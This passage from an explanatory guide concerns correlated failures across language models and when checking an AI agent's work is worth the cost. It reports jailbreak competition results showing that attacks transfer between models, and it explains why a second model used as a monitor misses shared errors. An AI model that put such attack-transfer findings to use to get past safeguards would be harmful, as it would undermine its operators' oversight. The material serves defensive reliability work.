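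Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern in their competition. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks selected for breaking Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt a successful attack to other models, which may have increased the overlap. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) adds that models from the same developer tend to have similar weaknesses.

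Models also share ordinary errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that judges another's answers will therefore tend to accept the mistakes it would make itself.

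How much two models' errors overlap depends heavily on the pair. In four example pairs from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), both models gave the same wrong answer in 2.1 to 46.5 per cent of the cases where at least one was wrong. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of models gain more from voting if the models have different architectures, probably because their errors overlap less. A company that wants a second model as a check should therefore try several and measure how often each goes wrong on the same documents as the first.

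Changing models does not help if the document is false. Two careful models would both report the false Spotify charge of 51.0. The second model would help more if it read a different source, which is also why voting works best with separate websites.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check that catches every error in time is worth making if

probability of an error × loss from the error > cost of the check

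Suppose an assistant compiles a reading list on which one title in five is off topic. The reader loses five minutes on each off-topic title, so the expected loss is one minute per title. If checking a title takes two minutes, she should start reading without checking.

Now suppose an agent prepares a transfer of 50,000 euros, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the account number is wrong and the money is lost. The expected loss is 50 euros. Phoning the payee on a known number takes perhaps 10 euros' worth of time, so the call is worth making, even though an error is 200 times less likely than on the reading list. It would be worth making at any error probability above 10 / 50,000, or 0.02 per cent.

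If a check catches only some errors, its expected saving is the expected loss multiplied by the share it catches. Suppose all the wrong account numbers come from attacks and the two models overlap as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. A second model would then catch 10 per cent of the errors and save an expected 5 euros. That may be more than it costs to run, but the remaining expected loss is 45 euros, so the phone call is still worthwhile.

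Errors are also more likely on large payments because attackers prefer them, so an error rate measured on small everyday transfers may be far too low for a transfer of 50,000 euros. A detector alarm is a reason to raise the estimated error probability further. The loss also depends on when the error is found. A reader can abandon a bad article after the first page, but a bank may be unable to recover a payment, so the check has to come before the transfer.

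Suppose that missing a relevant recall would cost the manager 20,000 euros, and that searching the report and asking another customer would take 50 euros' worth of her time. If these checks would find any omitted recall, they are worth making when more than 1 in 400 such summaries omits one. She has good reason to expect a higher rate from an assistant that often overlooks footnotes, so she should check for recalls even if the hidden text had no effect.
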